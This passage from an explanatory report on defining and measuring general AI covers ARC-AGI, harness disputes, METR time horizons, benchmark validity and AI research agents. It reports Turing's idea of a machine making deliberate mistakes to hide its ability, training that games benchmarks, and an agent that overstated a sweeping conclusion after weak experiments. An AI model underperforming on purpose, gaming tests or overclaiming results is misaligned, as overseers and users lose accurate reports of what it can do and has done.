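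His definition makes generality relative to a set of tasks, a distribution μ that gives each task a probability, a measure of performance Π, and a budget B of resources such as time and memory. The generality of a system A is its average performance on tasks τ drawn from that distribution:

G_μ(A; B) = E_{τ∼μ}[Π(τ, A; B)]

Suppose there are ten kinds of task, and a machine does nine perfectly but always fails at plumbing. It scores 90% if all ten are equally common, but 40% if plumbing makes up 60% of the tasks. Majumdar concludes that a claim to have built AGI is undefined, rather than false, until somebody specifies the tasks and the budget. He also rejects "human-level" as a formal definition, because people differ and there is no official list of what they do.

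Majumdar also argues that a tiny change in the distribution of tasks can stop a system from counting as general. This is a concern for systems that barely qualify. Suppose the standard is success on 90% of tasks. If a machine succeeds on exactly 90% and plumbing is among its failures, making plumbing slightly more common will disqualify it. But a machine that succeeds on 95% will stay above 90% after any change that shifts less than five percentage points of probability between tasks.

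His argument about verification draws on Rice's theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation. The theorem applies to properties that depend only on what programs do, not on how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

To see why, suppose a checker could always tell from a program's code whether it is generally intelligent. For any program P, we could write a second program that runs P and then, if P finishes, behaves exactly like a system known to be generally intelligent. This second program is generally intelligent if P finishes and does nothing useful if P runs forever. The checker could therefore tell whether any program will finish, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

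The trick needs unlimited time. If the definition gives the machine an hour for each task, as a budget like Majumdar's can, a tester can run the machine for an hour and see what it does. She also doesn't need certainty. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 6,600 tasks drawn at random from the distribution are enough to estimate a machine's success rate to within two percentage points with 99% confidence.

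Rice's theorem, like the Ingenia theorem, is about a method that has to work in every case. It rules out a general method for deciding whether a program sorts lists correctly, but programmers have proved that many particular sorting programs do. Similarly, people can test a particular machine even if they can't certify all possible machines.

Majumdar applies the result to machines that improve themselves, and says that a scheme that requires a machine to certify its own general intelligence is ill-posed. Trial and error doesn't require that certification. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for instance, relies on test scores.

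## Can benchmarks and working definitions replace an agreed definition?

The Darwin Gödel Machine scored its agents on programming tests without waiting for a definition of intelligence. Many researchers would defend the whole field in a similar way, arguing that a group can adopt a working definition, build a test on it, see what goes wrong, and revise the definition or the test. NACA's engineers did this with flying qualities, but they had pilots to tell them when their requirements were wrong. AI researchers need some other way to learn that their definitions or tests are wrong.

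### Turing's substitute for a definition

Turing made the best-known early proposal of this kind in 1950. He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too unclear to be worth discussing, and replaced it with a game. He adapted it from a party game in which a man and a woman in another room send typed answers to an interrogator, who tries to work out which is which. In Turing's imitation game, a machine replaces one of them. He predicted that in about fifty years machines would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning.

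The imitation game is a test for human-level AI that doesn't require a definition of it. It can also measure progress, because, as Roitblat notes, one can count the minutes until the judge decides she is talking to a computer. The judge may ask about anything, so a machine with one narrow skill won't last long.

As a target, though, the game rewards resemblance to a person, which isn't the same as ability, so a laboratory that aimed only to win would have a reason to make its machine worse at arithmetic. Turing, who knew the difference, suggested that a machine might make deliberate mistakes so that its accuracy wouldn't give it away. In his sample conversation, the player pauses for half a minute over an addition and then gets it wrong.

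The philosopher Ned Block raised a different objection in 1981. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length and looks up its replies, so it would pass the test without thinking. Nobody could build it, because even if each remark had only ten sensible replies, there would be 10^100 conversations of a hundred remarks, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The example shows that passing doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. It doesn't settle how strongly a pass counts as evidence of intelligence, a question that comes up again with every later benchmark.

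### Intelligence as efficiency

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence in a way intended to be measurable, as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much practice it had and how much the tasks differ from that practice. If two players reach the same skill at an unfamiliar board game, one after 50 games and the other after 50 million, the first is more intelligent by this definition. A company can improve a system's skill by paying for more data, so a high score on a familiar task is little evidence of intelligence in this sense.

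Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) turns his definition into a target by defining AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

Yann LeCun and his co-authors reject Chollet's definition in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. Chollet admits that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense, which they call a contradiction in terms. But their complaint is about the word "general", and Chollet could drop it without changing anything he measures. More importantly, they concede that definitions based on learning come with an obvious measure, the speed of adapting to a new task. Definitions based on performance need an ever-growing list of tasks.

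### Three versions of one benchmark

The first version, ARC-AGI-1, appeared with Chollet's definition in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. The rule might be to complete a pattern or to let objects fall. The puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old answers doesn't help. People spend about 30 seconds on each.

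In the first public competition, in 2020, the best of 913 teams solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles with a program that tried one combination of hand-written operations after another. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best score on the private set rose from 33% to 55.5% during 2024. Language models that answered at once did badly whatever their size, and *ARC-AGI-3* says that this was still true in March 2026. Scores jumped when OpenAI released models that reason at length before they answer. The working definition succeeded here, because benchmark scores correctly indicated that larger models still lacked something and then rose when researchers found a way to supply it.

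*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) questioned whether the success of one of these models, o3, showed intelligence or only the limits of the puzzles. Chollet's team had already planned a harder version. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but combined several rules in each puzzle, which took people about five minutes to solve. The winning entry in that year's competition scored 24.03%, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the series.

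Both versions had the same flaw. The designers kept the test puzzles secret so that nobody could memorise the answers, but the secret puzzles were much like the public ones. A company could have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions by computer and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, the secret puzzles would contain little that was new to the model. The foundation believes that something like this happened, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence includes a test in which it gave Google's Gemini 3 a puzzle as bare numbers, without mentioning ARC. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours that ARC uses for those numbers. So the model had probably seen a good deal of ARC material, though this doesn't show how much of its score came from that.

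A small specialised system shows this weakness more clearly. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a 75-million-parameter network that the company trained from scratch on ARC data. Training it and generating its answers took a little over four hours on one chip, and it solved about 76% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. The company reported these results itself, and the network scored only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. Still, a network trained only on grid puzzles reached a score that people had taken as a sign of general reasoning.

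For the third version, released in March 2026, the foundation changed the format. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games on a 64-by-64 grid, and nobody tells the player the rules or even the goal. She has to press keys or click on squares and see what happens. The private games deliberately differ from the public ones. To follow Chollet's definition, the score depends on how many actions a player takes. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and a machine finishes it in a, then, leaving aside a cap for very quick solutions, the machine's score for the level is

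(h / a)²

A machine that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more than early ones.

No leading model reached 1% on ARC-AGI-3 at launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* put Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 0.37%. The foundation then revised the scoring rule, and under the April version Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was first with 0.50%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the record had risen from 7.8% to 30.2% by July. This report takes its latest scores from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in November 2026.

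| Version | What a solver has to do | Early best score | GPT-6.2, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infer one rule from a few examples | About 20% (2020 competition) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Infer and combine several rules | 24% (2025 competition) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Discover the rules and the goal of a game by playing it | 0.5% (launch, revised rule) | 100% |

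The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games. It gave each game to ten members of the public and kept only the games that at least two of them finished, so a typical person would not score 100%. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones.

### One model, two scores

ARC Prize ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on the same private games in two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes a game's screens to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The model scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in the other, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

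In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down and loses the rest of its reasoning after every move. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record in long games.

OpenAI had complained about the foundation's harness in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to work out the game again at every turn. The harness also discarded the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Retaining the model's reasoning and summarising old material raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but the foundation's own runs with Astra support its complaint. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra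 scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, well above its best result in the Standard harness.

The right number depends on whether remembering one's thoughts is part of the intelligence being tested or part of the equipment. The foundation thinks a future AGI should manage with the plain interface, which also lets the foundation compare models from different companies on equal terms. OpenAI replies that its customers use the model with its memory switched on. People keep their memories between moves, which favours OpenAI's view if the purpose is to compare machines with people. Chollet's definition doesn't settle the question, and nobody had much reason to ask it until a model could play the games well. Simon's architect similarly discovered his requirements after he had started building.

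Confusing Astra's two scores causes more trouble than having two. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though the scores came from different harnesses. The fairer comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large gain in a few months. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* includes results from both harnesses, so GPT-6.2's 100% shouldn't be compared with Astra's 62.7% either.

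The verdict also depends on what counts as efficient. Astra, at its highest reasoning setting in the Provider Adapter, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. But only moves in the game count as actions, and there is no limit on how long the model can think between them. People would have been well ahead if the benchmark had counted money instead. The 62.7% run cost about $26,000, or roughly $475 for each of the 55 games, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus a small bonus for each success.

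### Levels and profiles

Two other working definitions try to cover a wider range of abilities than puzzles do. One, *Levels of AGI* by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades how well a system performs, from "Emerging" to "Superhuman", and how many kinds of task it can do. People who disagree about where AGI begins could still use it to agree on a particular system's level, but they would first have to agree on the tasks, because the scheme doesn't specify them.

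The other is *A Definition of AGI* (2025), in which Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They divide this standard into ten broad abilities and score systems on them. Their definition takes a position on the question that Morris and colleagues leave open, so it gives researchers a more specific target but is also easier to dispute.

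The two approaches would be useful in different ways for a machine whose abilities are uneven. Suppose a machine is excellent at nine of ten abilities but can't retain anything new from one day to the next. If the abilities count equally, it scores 90%, which sounds close to human, but an employer would have to train it again every morning. Ten separate scores would show her this problem, whereas a single grade might hide it. A grade is more useful for distinguishing a machine that matches most people from one that outperforms everybody.

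Both schemes use people as the standard, but using tests designed for people on machines is risky. Roitblat points out that intelligence tests rely on proxies that are easy to score, such as a child's vocabulary size. Among children who grew up with the same language, a large vocabulary tends to correlate with other abilities. A language model's designers determine its vocabulary, so vocabulary size doesn't measure how well the model learns. A machine may also have trained on many similar tests. Anyone who gives a machine a human test therefore has to check again that the score correlates with the ability.

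### When a measure becomes a target

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in the economy tended to break down once governments tried to use them for control. The popular version, known as Goodhart's law, is that when a measure becomes a target it stops being a good measure. Roitblat quotes Chollet, who made nearly the same point in 2019 when he warned that optimising for one metric often leads to shortcuts in everything people aren't measuring.

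A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose a system's score is the sum of its real ability A and an independent advantage E that applies only to this benchmark, such as having practised on similar questions. If both follow a bell curve across systems, with variances σ_A² and σ_E², then a system that scores s points above average has an expected ability above average of

s × σ_A² / (σ_A² + σ_E²)

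When ability and E have equal variance, a system that scores 20 points above average is probably about 10 points above average in ability. If companies then start competing on the benchmark, and some prepare for it much more than others, the variance of E might triple. The same 20 points would then indicate only 5 points of ability. The score would still be evidence of ability, but weaker evidence, and people who kept interpreting it the old way would overestimate the system.

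Goodhart's law can ruin a good measure, but some benchmarks never measured what people thought they did. Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure, and Bean and colleagues reviewed language-model benchmarks for it in 2025. Roitblat gives an example from a family of benchmarks meant to test common sense. In one question, councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, and the machine has to say who "they" are. A second version changes "feared" to "advocated". People answer using what they know about councils and protests. A machine might do equally well because "feared" appears more often near "councillors" in its training text, in which case the benchmark would be measuring word associations instead of common sense.

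Scoring can go wrong even when the task is exactly what people care about. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems, and a model's solution counts as correct if it passes automatic tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models had often failed. OpenAI found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A perfect programmer could therefore lose up to 16 points out of 100. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which would raise their scores. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured how well models could program.

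Two models could have reached the same score in different ways, one by solving the problems and the other partly by remembering them. The audit is also an example of the kind of revision that defenders of working definitions have in mind, since people checked the failures one by one and found that the benchmark was at fault in many of them. But SWE-bench Verified had been a leading measure of progress for some time before anyone published these figures, and researchers may have chosen designs based on its scores.

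### Passing without the ability

Roitblat's objection would apply even to a benchmark with perfect scoring. He says that nobody can infer how a system solved a problem from the fact that it did, and that trying to do so commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Even if a general intelligence would pass the test, a system that passes isn't necessarily a general intelligence. He compares this to trying to infer who took some cookies from the fact that they are missing.

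In early 2025, he described how a model might pass ARC-AGI without reasoning. A program would generate all the grid patterns that the puzzles allow, and human workers would label each with its rule. A model trained on the labels would only reproduce the workers' decisions. The foundation later suspected that the leading models had been trained in a similar way, but with practice puzzles and solutions supplied by machines rather than people.

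The logical point is correct, but it applies to every inference from an effect to a cause, and people make good inferences of that kind all the time. If only one child was at home, the missing cookies are fairly strong evidence. What matters is how likely the result would be under the other explanation. Write G for "the system has the general ability", S for "it relies on a shortcut", and assume that one or the other is true. By Bayes's theorem,

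P(G | pass) / P(S | pass) = [P(G) / P(S)] × [P(pass | G) / P(pass | S)]

Suppose that before the test we give a system a 10% chance of having the general ability and a 90% chance of relying on a shortcut. Suppose also that a system with the ability passes 90% of the time. If systems that use shortcuts pass 45% of the time, a pass raises the probability that this one has the ability to only 18%. If they pass 3% of the time, a pass raises it to 77%.

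A good benchmark is therefore one on which shortcuts fail. The result from Cognizant's small network suggests that ARC-AGI-1 no longer met this standard by 2026, at least on its public puzzles. ARC-AGI-3's designers tried to make shortcuts less likely to work by making the hidden games unlike the public ones, and some evidence suggests they succeeded. Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one game when it used a harness that researchers had tailored to a few public games. On another game it scored 0% with or without the harness, so the hand-made strategy didn't transfer.

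Roitblat could answer that people can only guess how well unknown shortcuts would do. That is a fair worry about any single test, but it matters less when a system does well on many unrelated tasks that nobody had prepared it for, because it would have to get lucky on each one separately. It also matters less when the task is the goal. Roitblat accepts benchmarks for reading X-rays, since a hospital wants the right diagnosis and doesn't mind how the machine gets it. For human-level AI, the method matters mainly because it affects how well a machine will do on untested tasks.

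### Should this be the field's goal?

The ARC Prize foundation has described itself on its website as "The North Star to AGI". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think AI research shouldn't have AGI as its goal, because that makes it harder for researchers to choose good goals. They don't argue that AGI is unreachable.

Part of their case is that vague goals lead to vague experiments, a problem they call underspecification. If nobody has defined "imagination", researchers can claim that a model has it because the model links objects with their surroundings, and no result could prove them wrong. They also say that AI papers blur exploratory research, which looks for something interesting, with confirmatory research, which tests a claim made in advance. With a goal as loose as AGI, a team can run an experiment and then present whatever it finds as progress toward the goal.

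They also describe what they call the goal lottery, in which a field adopts its goals through luck or incentives instead of merit. Chasing the top score on a popular benchmark earns money and reputation, even when the score poorly reflects how models perform in use. For this reason they remain somewhat sceptical of the ARC-AGI benchmark, even though its designers intended it to encourage a wider variety of research. Fashion can also misdirect research. Researchers neglected many-layered neural networks for decades while companies poured money into expert systems, which are programs built from hand-written rules.

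They argue that generality lets people postpone decisions. They list eight things that machine-learning researchers have meant by the word, including the variety of tasks a system performs, the variety of data it accepts and its success on data unlike its training data. A team that promises "generality" doesn't have to say which of these it means or who would benefit.

In place of AGI, they want many goals, each specific enough that people can tell whether it is worthwhile and whether anyone has met it. They recommend spreading computing power more evenly among different approaches, and giving experts from other fields and the people the technology affects more say in choosing the goals. If researchers insist on one overall aim, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings.

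They then consider the view that AGI is a good goal and only needs better definitions. They credit Morris and colleagues with separating disagreements about goals, predictions and risks, and admit that they can't rule out a version of the goal that avoids the problems. But they argue that people usually want AGI as a goal because it gives the field a single vision, which conflicts with having many specific ones. They add that the words "intelligence" and "general" raise such high expectations that careful definitions won't stop people from exaggerating.

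The last reason is about publicity. It may be true, but it gives a laboratory no reason to doubt its own measurements. The case for variety is stronger and agrees with what Lehman and Stanley found about stepping stones. But specific goals can also produce stepping stones, as work on translation produced the transformer, so a field that took the advice to pursue specific goals might still arrive at human-level AI.

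Their proposed overall aim, "benefiting human beings", is at least as hard to define as human-level intelligence, and people disagree about it at least as much. They answer that established methods can find out whether a technology meets people's needs, and that democratic procedures can deal with the disagreements. If that is good enough for human benefit, a defender of AGI might ask why working definitions and open argument aren't good enough for intelligence.

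### Do the revisions get closer to the target?

Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported in spring 2026 that Chollet said rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 would mean real progress toward AGI. When Astra nearly completed the benchmark in September, the foundation called the result a milestone but did not claim that Astra was AGI. It said it had made clear at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It also said it was already considering what the next benchmarks should test.

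Chollet's definition has stayed roughly the same since 2019, so it is partly unfair to accuse the foundation of moving the goalposts. The foundation has changed the tests because each covered less of the definition than people had hoped. Chollet has also said when he would stop, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote his view that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for people and impossible for AI. By that criterion, people would serve as the standard, much as pilots did for aeroplanes, and nobody would need a complete list of human abilities.

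The revisions have exposed real gaps. In the November results, Thinking Machines' model Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on the first version, 81.7% on the second and 2.55% on the third. From the first two scores alone, it would have seemed nearly as good as the leaders, which scored above 97% on every version except the second. In terms of the hidden string, the third version seems to score some bits that the earlier ones left out.

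The time between a version's release and a near-perfect score has also shrunk, from more than five years for the first version to about six months for the third. This could mean that newer models learn unfamiliar things more easily, as Chollet's definition requires, or that companies have become quicker at preparing for the current benchmark. One way to tell is to test existing models on a new version before anyone has had time to prepare. The models of March 2026 scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in the plain harness, so what they had learned from grid puzzles didn't carry over there. If existing models did about as well as people on the day a fourth version was released, and again on a fifth made by somebody else, that would be much better evidence that the series was getting closer to its target.

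But all three versions consist of tasks that people can finish in minutes and a computer can score exactly. The foundation acknowledges that the games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed mechanics and closed goals, and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. It is considering how to test open-ended innovation, but Deutsch's point that nobody can automate the judging may apply there. If designers revise a benchmark only where they can automate the scoring, they may fill many gaps without ever testing the abilities that need a judge. Researchers would make the fastest progress on the abilities they could measure, and rising scores wouldn't show whether the others were improving too.

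Using judges would be slower and more expensive. A company could give a machine a month of an employee's ordinary work and ask her colleagues to judge it without telling them whether she or the machine had done it. Their opinions would vary, and they might be unable to explain them. NACA's engineers had the same trouble with pilots' opinions but still derived usable requirements from them, though it took more than twenty years.

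## How far has iteration brought AI, and would anyone know if it had arrived?

Judges' opinions are slow and expensive to collect, so most of the evidence about AI's progress comes from tasks that a computer can score. Companies also train their models on such tasks, which makes it harder to tell how far the progress extends.

### Abilities nobody specified

In training, a language model first learns to predict the next piece of text. The loss is defined exactly, without reference to arithmetic, translation or programming, but all of these occur in text. To predict what comes after "347 + 285 =", a model needs either to have seen that sum before or to have some way of adding.

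In 2020, researchers at OpenAI showed GPT-3 a few worked sums and then asked it to solve new ones. The largest version got 80% of three-digit additions right, while a version with less than a tenth as many parameters got fewer than 10% right. The researchers also searched the training text for 2,000 additions and found only 17, so the model can't have memorised most of the answers.

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model only to continue lists of moves from the board game Othello. They gave it no rules or description of the board, but nearly all the moves it predicted were legal. By examining the activity inside the network, they could work out which squares held which discs. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the predicted moves changed to match.

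An exact target can therefore produce abilities that nobody had in mind when choosing it, as Agüera y Arcas argues. But the loss doesn't show which abilities will come with it. According to Zvi, in *AI #197*, OpenAI recently published the perplexity of its models over time and suggested it as a way to follow progress. Perplexity is another way of stating the average loss:

perplexity = e^(average loss)

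A model with a perplexity of 8 is as unsure of the next word, on average, as someone choosing between eight equally likely words. Perplexity has an advantage over a benchmark because nobody has to decide which tasks matter. But it may fall because a model has learned more facts or because it reasons better, and the number alone doesn't show which.

After this stage, companies train models to do tasks. When a computer can check the answers, one common method has the model try the same problem many times, say 16, and scores each attempt 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If four attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure 0.25 below. The algorithm then makes the steps in successful attempts more likely and the steps in failed ones less likely, in proportion to these differences. Like the thief with the combination lock, the model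 learns nothing if all 16 attempts fail, because none is better than average.

This is a kind of reinforcement learning, and it needs a test that a computer can run millions of times. Mathematics and programming have many such tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, says that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in both fields. The method is harder to apply to work like deciding what to research next, because nobody can say exactly what would count as a good decision, and it may take a long time to find out whether it was one.

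### How long a task can a model finish?

The best-known measure of progress comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled people to do tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the model's 50% horizon as the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. Task length means the time a person would need, and the model usually finishes faster.

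To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to the model's results. If t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and β describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

If β is 1 and the 50% horizon is 16 hours, the model should succeed 80% of the time on four-hour tasks, but 99% of the time only on tasks of just under ten minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring it would require many more tasks, including very short ones. That horizon would still matter to anyone who needs work to be right nearly every time, and it would be much shorter than the 50% horizon.

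Horizons have grown very quickly. The 80% horizon rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, as Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. METR put that model's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, but its tasks weren't long enough to measure reliably beyond that.

The individual estimates are rough. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* quotes METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, as about 4.9 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 10.4. An error of that size matters little to a trend spanning several orders of magnitude, but it makes comparisons between successive models unreliable.

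The trend has also surprised people who follow it closely. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast from early 2026 that the longest 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours, and probably between 15 and 40, by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 came out soon afterwards with a horizon of about 12 hours, up from the previous record of about five.

METR has had to keep changing its tasks to keep up with AI progress. METR (2026) introduced a larger set in January and expected to make further changes. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length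 doubles every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth in a year. A working week is about 40 hours, the top of the range in that early forecast, although the tasks are no longer quite the same.

A week-long horizon doesn't mean a model can do any job for a week, because METR chose tasks that are self-contained, clearly specified and easy to score automatically, and most jobs consist largely of other kinds of work. In follow-up work, METR found similar growth in other fields, but the horizons varied widely. It expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all the tasks people are paid to do.

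### Two other measures

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single number. Epoch assumes that each model has an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, and that a model's expected score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as its ability increases relative to the difficulty. It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores. This lets it compare two models that were tested on different benchmarks, provided that other models' scores link those benchmarks.

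On this scale GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The last rise, of 17 points in 13 months, was faster than the one before it. The points mean little by themselves, but Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon, so 17 points correspond to a horizon more than ten times as long. The two measures agree fairly well, but this is only weak evidence for either, because both depend mainly on tasks that a computer can score. The index also leaves out any ability that none of its benchmarks test.

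FrontierMath, also from Epoch, is a set of original problems by professional mathematicians, with answers that a program can check. Its hardest level, Tier 4, is meant to be as hard as research. When Epoch released Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 98% on the corrected Tier 4, and Epoch then declared that level saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best models.

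This result is impressive because mathematicians expected Tier 4 to stay hard for AI for years. But its problems are about as well structured as problems can be. A mathematician has already found each question, which is much of a mathematician's work, and knows that it has a definite answer.

The same model did less well on other tests. Live Science reports that the firm Artificial Analysis ranked Astra lower than its predecessor on a benchmark of workplace tasks from 44 occupations. Zvi similarly found Astra's successor, GPT-6.2, more intelligent but in many ways less useful. That is one user's opinion, but it is the kind of evidence that test pilots supplied and that an automatic score can't provide.

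### The same models at work

In 2026 OpenAI and Google began publishing figures on how often AI succeeds at real tasks inside their companies. Naam used them to estimate the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. He got about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for unclear requests and broken tools. Task lengths estimated from benchmarks were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

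Some of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and someone who knows it well might finish up to ten times as fast. Dividing the 33-fold gap by 10 still leaves benchmark horizons more than three times too long. Scoring probably accounts for some of the rest, because a program can pass its tests and still be something that no colleague would accept. METR found that performance drops substantially when somebody judges the whole result instead of running automatic tests on it.

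Even a hundredfold gap would amount to fewer than seven doublings, so it wouldn't matter for long if real-world horizons were growing as fast as benchmark ones. Naam says they aren't. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the benchmark trend predicts. However, people who come to trust a model may give it harder tasks of the same length, which would keep its success rate low even as it improved. This is hard to rule out from the company data, whereas METR gives every model the same tasks.

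### A search with an evaluator

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, shows how much trial and error can do when somebody supplies a good test. The user gives it a working program, however crude, and an evaluator, which is a piece of code that scores any new version. The system then repeats these steps:

1. Choose an earlier program from a database, along with a few others for ideas.
2. Ask a language model to propose a change.
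3. Run the new program and score it with the evaluator.
4. Put the program and its scores in the database, where later rounds can build on it.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the system as a generator and an evaluator, which is how Simon described a searcher in 1976. The generator is much better than a random one because it is a language model that has learned some programming and can use the earlier attempts as input.

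*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system it describes found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The standard method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49, which nobody had improved on for this case in 56 years. The researchers also tried the system on over 50 open problems in mathematics, and it matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. At Google, the system sped up the training of the language models it runs on.

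In most of the mathematical cases the evaluator is simple. To find the largest network with some property, for example, it runs the program, checks that the resulting network has the property, and returns the network's size. Novikov and colleagues call their reliance on automatic evaluation a key advantage, but also a limitation because it excludes anything that needs experiments by hand. In their diagram of the system, people decide what to look for and AlphaEvolve works out how to get it.

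Deciding what to look for was also hard. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would lead it to valid solutions. They had to run a search, see what it produced, and restate what they wanted. This partly supports Roitblat, who says people do the structuring. It also counts against the problem-first argument, because the experts worked out an exact statement of the problem by trying to solve a rough version of it.

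### A search without one

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested what happens when nobody supplies an evaluator. They took the main question from each of two research papers that had been submitted to a leading conference but not yet made public. One question was about controlling the personality a language model adopts, and the other was about detecting when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model is used to. For each question, they gave an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of model usage, and computers for experiments. Each paper's original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

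The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had done all the engineering. They had surveyed the literature, run hundreds of experiments and repaired their own computing setup when it failed. Nine of the 11 colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors. The agents' first ideas were sensible and resembled what the authors had tried at the start, but the agents gave up on them after small, weak experiments and didn't find better ones.

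The agent working on tables considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours. It had 110 hours left, but instead of starting again, it wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the kind it had been looking for could work. Its reviewer called this conclusion a huge leap from a few failures.

The agents did have a progress signal, because they could ask other AI models to review their drafts. The AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, which made each draft a little easier to defend but no more interesting. Minsky would have recognised this as hill climbing on a false peak. To do better, the agents would have had to abandon a nearly finished paper and start again from a draft that looked worse.

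Kirgis and colleagues think a reliable AI reviewer could help train better researchers, since it would provide the test that research lacks. Their experiment can't show whether such a reviewer exists, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

The study is small. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. They had also spent months on the questions, while the agents had days, though neither agent used even half of its model budget. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. But their prediction could easily have been wrong, since the 12 colleagues they surveyed had given a median 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. A rerun with GPT-5.6 Sol on one question failed in much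 the same way.

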